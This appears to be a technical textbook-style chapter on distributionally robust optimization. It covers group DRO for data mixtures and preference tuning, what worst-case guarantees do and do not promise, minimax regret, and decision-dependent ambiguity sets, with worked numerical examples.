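Balanced data work well, but it is often unnecessary to collect data until all groups are equally large, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, balanced training data gave an average accuracy over groups of 92.1%, and a tenth of all possible mixtures gave at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixtures of each of four image and text datasets, and many unbalanced mixtures did as well as the balanced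 one.

They also calculated which change in the group proportions would raise accuracy fastest. On a version of Waterbirds, repeating cases from small groups until the groups were balanced gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% for the original data. Repeating cases to reach the calculated proportions gave 54.1%, and discarding cases to reach them gave 84.8%. For discarding cases until the groups are balanced, the published figures are 83.7% for the worst group and 77.7% for the average over groups. At least one of these must be wrong, because the worst group's accuracy cannot be higher than the average.

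Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale when they decide how much of the training text should come from sources such as web pages, books and code. In 2023 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used group DRO for this in a method called DoReMi. They trained a small reference model, and then a second small model with group DRO, treating each source as a group. The group losses were excess losses measured against the reference model, like those in the last section. They then used the average group weights as the proportions of text from each source when training a model about 30 times larger in the ordinary way.

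On a collection with 22 sources, the large model reached the accuracy of a model trained with the default proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher. The objection that reweighting fades is weaker here because the proportions continue to matter when a large language model sees most of its text only about once and does not fit it perfectly.

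But the default proportions were a weak baseline. In 2024 Mayee Chen and colleagues compared DoReMi and several later methods with drawing equally from every source. None of the existing methods consistently had a lower average perplexity than equal sampling, and some were up to 6.9 points worse. The models tested were much smaller than the largest in the DoReMi study, so these results do not refute DoReMi's, but they show that any such comparison should include equal sampling.

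Researchers have also applied group DRO to *preference tuning*, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2024 Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues introduced group robust preference optimization, which gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly. On survey questions answered by people in different countries, it did better than standard preference tuning for the worst-off groups.

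However, a robust objective cannot remove a real disagreement between groups. Suppose that 70% of a large group prefer answer A, 70% of a small group prefer answer B, and the model cannot tell which group a user belongs to. If the large group supplies 90% of the data, ordinary training gives A a probability of 66%, and the log loss is 0.61 in the large group and 0.88 in the small one. Group DRO gives each answer 50%, and the loss is 0.69 in both groups. This lowers the small group's loss, but the model's predictions no longer favor either answer.

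### When group DRO is worth trying

Group DRO is best suited to tasks with accurate group labels, enough validation cases from every group, and a deployment distribution that differs from the training data only in how common the groups are. Even then, subsampling usually does as well with much less computation, so it makes sense to try it first. Group DRO can still do much better, as it does on MultiNLI, but nobody has a reliable way to predict which other datasets will give the same result. It has done poorly when the deployment cases came from a new domain, when the cases within a group changed, and when an algorithm had guessed the groups wrongly. In those situations, a few hundred labeled cases from the deployment distribution would probably help more than a better weighting of the training data.

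## What a worst-case guarantee promises, premise by premise

The guarantee behind DRO is conditional. Let 𝒫 be the ambiguity set, Q the deployment distribution and x̂ the model or decision that DRO selects. The lowest worst-case risk over the set is

V = min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

If Q belongs to 𝒫, then E_Q[ℓ(x̂, Z)] ≤ V.

The proof takes one line, because the risk under Q cannot exceed the highest risk over a set that contains Q. To rely on the result, a user also needs a loss that measures what matters, an optimizer that finds the worst case, enough data to estimate V, and a V low enough to be useful.

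### A bound, an optimum and an average

Suppose a company has two models that detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two hospitals' patients. The table gives each model's average log loss.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Any fixed model has a worst-case bound, whether or not DRO produced the model. Model A's loss, for example, is at most 0.50 for every mix of patients. DRO selects model B because its bound of 0.35 is lower. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this as the smallest bound of its kind, and a robust model is optimal in this sense.

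The theorem does not imply that the robust model will also perform well on average, though people often infer this. If 90% of patients come from hospital 1, A's average loss is 0.14 and B's is 0.305. B has the lower average loss only if hospital 2 supplies more than 57% of the patients. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that DRO need not do better than ERM under shifts other than the worst case.

Robustness does not always worsen average performance. In linear regression, if the model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the same coefficients minimize both the ordinary risk and the worst-case risk over any φ-divergence ball. Robustness can even appear to improve average performance. When Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognize 120 dog breeds, the correct breed was among the top five predictions 28% of the time with ERM and 38% with DRO. They suspect that DRO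 acted as a regularizer, which is a separate benefit from the one in the theorem.

### Coverage

If the company sells model B to a third hospital with a different scanner, the bound of 0.35 no longer applies, because no mixture of the first two hospitals includes the new images. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that omitting a group can make group DRO useless or harmful for that group. In any population with at least two groups, there is a group for which, if it is omitted, ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO on those groups has a solution with a higher risk than ERM on the omitted group, or both.

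The reason is simple with two groups. Suppose that training covers only group 1 and that some model has lower risk on that group than ERM's model. That model must do worse on group 2, since otherwise its average risk over the population would be lower than that of ERM's model, which is the lowest possible. The result does not mean that every omitted group suffers.

The same problem affects DRO without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of digits, mostly handwritten, and tested them on typewritten ones. The table shows error rates in percent on the typewritten digits for ERM and for DRO with a chi-square ball.

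| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.1 | 10.4 | 21.1 | 14.3 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Their ball contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1 in 101, so it covers the typewritten digits only in the last two rows. DRO also helped when typewritten digits had a share of 0.1%, so it can be useful even for a subpopulation the ball doesn't cover. With no typewritten digits in training, DRO made little difference overall and did worse on the sixes.

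New kinds of shift can also reverse the ranking of methods. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) reports that methods that protect against the directions of shift seen in training were best when the test data shifted only in those directions, but did worse than ordinary least squares once some of the shift was in a new direction.

The best reply is that the bound holds even if Q is outside the set, as long as some distribution in the set has at least as high a risk for the chosen model. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) give an example from principal component analysis, which summarizes many variables by the few directions that retain the most variance. They choose the directions with the best worst-case performance across several source domains. Because performance depends only on the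 covariance matrix, these directions are also worst-case optimal over all domains whose covariance is a weighted average of the source covariances, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

They tested this on measurements of carbon dioxide, water and energy exchanged between ecosystems and the atmosphere, with climate regions as domains. Across 20 ways of dividing the regions, the worst-case share of variance explained rose by a median of 25.6% in the source regions and 16.6% in the new ones. Average performance in the source regions fell by 7.5%. But no one can know in advance whether a new region's covariance will be a weighted average of the source regions' covariances.

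An assumption about the structure of the data can sometimes replace data from a missing group. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) simulates cases with two attributes, each either +1 or −1, and leaves the combination in which both are −1 out of training. ERM fails on that combination, while the proposed method extrapolates to it. The extrapolation requires the attributes to combine in a regular way.

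A shift inside a known group is harder to notice, because the group's label stays the same. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, designed both the CelebA test with glasses from the last section and the hierarchical version of DRO. Their ambiguity set lets each image's internal representation move a little, and farther in smaller groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on the CelebA test and on one that rotates the smallest group's digits by 90°.

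| Method | CelebA | CelebA, shifted | Colored digits | Colored digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Hierarchical set | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The larger set helped, but accuracy on CelebA still fell by 18 points. A ball around each image's representation only roughly models how glasses change an image of a face.

### Measurement

The theorem bounds the training loss, which may be only a stand-in for what the user cares about. Since every error means a log loss of at least 0.69, model B's bound of 0.35 guarantees only that its error rate is at most 0.35/0.69, or about 51%, which is slightly worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

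The usual reply is that minimizing the log loss leads to few errors in the long run. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this idea. *Consistency* means that as the training loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate does too. An *excess error bound* is stronger, because it limits how far the error rate can be from its minimum when the training loss is a given distance from its own. For two classes and the log loss, a standard bound is

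excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

Because of the square root, a small excess in log loss can allow a much larger excess in error. Suppose 60% of patients of a certain type have pneumonia, and the model gives every patient of that type a probability just under 50%. Its log loss is only 0.02 above the minimum, but it misclassifies 60% of these patients, when the lowest possible error rate is 40%. That excess of 20 percentage points is almost exactly the most the bound allows.

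For a small set of known groups, a user can avoid most of this problem by measuring each group's error rate directly on new cases. This bounds the error rate under every mixture of the groups, but it doesn't rule out a better model. No such check is available when the loss omits something important, as with the autocomplete users who valued help with slang more than help with common words.

### Computation

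For many convex problems, duality gives the worst-case risk exactly. Even a dual calculation that stops early doesn't understate this risk, because every permitted value of the dual variables gives an upper bound. A direct search for the worst distribution can understate it, so a weak search, like a weak attack on a neural network, makes a model look more robust than it is.

With neural networks, the difficulty depends on what nature can change. If nature can only reweight cases or groups, the worst case for a fixed network depends only on a list of losses and is easy to compute. Training may still end at a poor network, whose bound holds but may not be the lowest achievable. If nature can change the inputs, even the worst case for a fixed network is hard to find. Sinha and colleagues' certificate avoids this difficulty only for smooth networks and small enough shifts.

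The hierarchical method combines both kinds of approximation. Jo and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but they estimate that bound with a single gradient step for each case. This can make the estimate too low, so it could be above or below the true worst-case risk. Their proof that the algorithm converges assumes convexity, which deep networks lack. The accuracies in the table are evidence that the method works on those shifts, but they do not guarantee its performance on every distribution in the set.

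### Generalization

In practice, the learner computes the worst case around a sample, whereas the theorem needs the worst case around the population. Duchi and Namkoong worked out how much this matters for φ-divergence balls with a fixed radius. For losses in a bounded range and a function φ(s) that grows like s^k, with k > 1, they proved that the robust model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order

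n^(−min(1/2, 1 − 1/k)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

A lower k gives large weights a smaller penalty, so the ball contains rarer subpopulations. The table shows this for a fixed radius of 4.5 on Duchi and Namkoong's scale. At k = 2, this radius gives a chi-square ball of radius 9 in the earlier notation.

| k | Smallest share covered | Rate | Extra data needed to halve the error |
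|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 10% | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 3.0% | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

The lower bound comes from rare events. Suppose the loss is M with a small probability p and zero otherwise. Nature can multiply p by a weight w as long as pw^k stays below some constant, so the largest possible w is proportional to p^(−1/k). The worst-case risk, pwM, is then proportional to M × p^(1 − 1/k). If p = 1/n, a sample of n cases contains no such event about 37% of the time, and in that case the worst-case risk computed from it is zero. The true value is of order M × n^(−(1 − 1/k)), which is the slow rate in the table.

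CVaR limits the weights, so it keeps the n^(−1/2) rate, but its error still grows as the subpopulation shrinks. In a sample of 10,000 cases, the worst 10% contains 1,000 cases and the worst 0.1% contains ten. A learner therefore needs a larger sample to get the same number of relevant cases from a rarer subpopulation.

These rates apply to the hardest problems. Duchi and Namkoong showed that, under smoothness conditions, the robust estimate has a normal distribution around the right value in the limit of large samples, with an error of the usual order n^(−1/2). Because this result holds only in the limit, a user with few rare cases cannot rely on it.

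The optimizer's curse applies to these bounds too. If each of 20 models has a bound that holds with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one bound fails, and the learner is likely to select a model whose bound is too low.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, therefore require the bound to hold for all decisions at once. Their set contains the distributions whose second moment is within a limit and under which no feasible decision has an expected loss more than ε above its average loss in the data. The ε needed shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/2) in any dimension, unlike the radius of a Wasserstein ball that must cover the true distribution. The approach also works for heavy-tailed, incomplete or outlier-corrupted data, and for data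 in which each case depends on the one before.

This set gives a valid upper bound on the risk but may not change the decision. By definition, the worst-case risk of any decision is at most its average loss plus ε. If the worst-case risk equals that limit for every decision, DRO adds ε to every average loss and selects the same decision as ERM, so it provides no additional protection.

### Usefulness

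A bound can satisfy all these conditions and still be too high to act on. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider choosing a hub to serve customers, where the cost is the customers' average squared distance to the hub. They prove that over a Wasserstein ball of small radius r, even the best hub has a worst-case cost of at least r/2 times the radius of the region where customers could live.

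If the ball's radius is 1 kilometer and the region's is 100 kilometers, the worst-case cost is at least 50. Suppose the recorded customers live close together, so the best hub has a cost of 4 for them. The guarantee is more than twelve times as high, because nature can move a few customers to the edge of the region. The planner can lower the guarantee by ruling out such moves, but she needs a reason to believe they won't happen.

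As with groups that stay hard, DRO can also concentrate on a distribution whose risk can hardly fall and accept poor performance elsewhere. *Minimax regret*, which is Savage's criterion applied to a set of distributions, compares each model with the best one for the same distribution:

min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of (R(x, P) − min over x′ of R(x′, P)).

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) illustrate the difference by comparing two estimates of a mean, 0.3 and 0.6, under squared error loss. The outcome is always 0.1 under P₁, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under P₂.

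| Estimate | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because its worst-case risk is 0.26 instead of 0.29. But almost all the risk under P₂ is unavoidable noise, and choosing 0.6 lowers that risk by only 0.03 while raising the risk under P₁ by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which DRO arguably chooses better. Suppose three models have risks of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 under P₁, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 under P₂. Minimax regret selects the second model, whose largest regret is 0.50, over the third, whose largest regret is 0.51. DRO selects the third, which is only 0.01 worse than the second under P₁ and is 0.50 better under P₂. If we remove the first model, minimax regret also selects the third, but its choice between the second and third should probably not depend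 on a model that neither criterion would select.

Minimax regret can also be too optimistic. Kurtz and van Parys point out that it may protect less against the worst case than trusting the forecast. Suppose the factory manager from the first section forecasts a breakdown probability of 0.21 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.25. If she trusts the forecast, she pays 20 for service, since skipping it would cost 21. Minimax regret leads her to skip service, because skipping costs at most 5 more than the better choice, whereas service could cost 19 more. Her worst-case cost rises from 20 to 25.

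Their alternative measures regret against other robust decisions. For each possible size of forecast error, they compare a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost achievable by someone who knew that size. They choose a decision that keeps this gap small for every size, so the planner does not have to pick a single radius.

The newest theory shows that the choice of criterion can matter greatly in regression. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, consider p predictors, m responses and a shift of Wasserstein distance at most ε, with squared distance as the transport cost. For very small shifts, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is approximately κε². With one predictor and one response, both with mean zero,

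κ = 1 + (coefficient)² + (residual variance)/(predictor variance).

For a coefficient of 2 and a variance ratio of 2, κ is 7, and a shift of 0.1 gives a regret of about 0.07. ERM and DRO both come within a constant factor of the optimum when the shift is small enough.

For larger shifts, ERM's regret can be arbitrarily high even when κ is low. DRO still achieves the best rate if there are few responses, but in general it can be worse by a factor of about √min(p, m) + √(m/κ). With 100 predictors, 100 responses and κ = 4, this factor is 15, ignoring constants. Minimax regret achieves the best rate, and so does least squares with a penalty of ε² times the square of the coefficient matrix's largest singular value. A robust criterion can therefore be the right way to judge a method but not the best objective to train on.

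Minimax regret is usually harder to compute than DRO because the learner must also know the lowest possible risk under each distribution. According to Kurtz and van Parys, minimizing it can be intractable even when the original problem is a simple linear program. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and Tu, 2023) made it practical for a list of known distributions and convex losses. The method estimates each minimum risk during training, and the paper shows that the resulting bias can be controlled. Nietert and Kuhn found an exact convex formulation for their regression problem.

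### When the decision changes the distribution

The theorem assumes that Q does not depend on the decision DRO selects. Suppose a shop charges $5 for an item and sells 50 a day. For every dollar it adds to the price, it loses 10 daily sales, but its planner doesn't know this. Her ambiguity set puts daily demand between 45 and 55, whatever the price, and she can charge at most $9. The robust choice is $9, with guaranteed revenue of 9 × 45 = $405 a day. The set contains the true demand at $5, but raising the price to $9 cuts demand to 10, which is outside the set, and the shop takes in only $90.

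Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, replace the fixed set 𝒫 with a set 𝒫(x) that depends on the decision:

min over x of max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

If the planner knows how demand responds to price and allows an error of 10% either way, the worst-case revenue at price x is 0.9x(100 − 10x). It is highest at $5, where it is $225. This guarantee holds, although it is lower than $405.

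Retraining on new data may not lead to this solution. After a month at $9, the planner would expect between 9 and 11 sales and would choose $9 again. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) calls such a decision a *stable point*, because it is optimal for the distribution it produces. The *performative optimum*, here $5, accounts for how each possible decision would change the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions repeated robust training converges quickly to a stable point, and it bounds how much worse that point can be than the performative optimum.

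Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested whether decision-dependent sets are worth the added complexity. In problems where a seller sets both prices and stock levels, these sets reduced the gap between predicted and actual cost by up to 65% on average, and the actual cost by up to 11%. In facility location problems, they reduced the actual cost by up to 7%. Medium and large pricing problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve, partly because a set that changes with the decision can make a convex problem nonconvex.

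These gains depend on a good model of how people respond. The experiments specified how average demand changes with prices or locations, but a real shop must estimate this from prices it has already charged. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) describes choosing a set of the right size, with a provable guarantee on new data, as a core remaining challenge. Past sales alone cannot determine that size for a price far from any the shop has charged.
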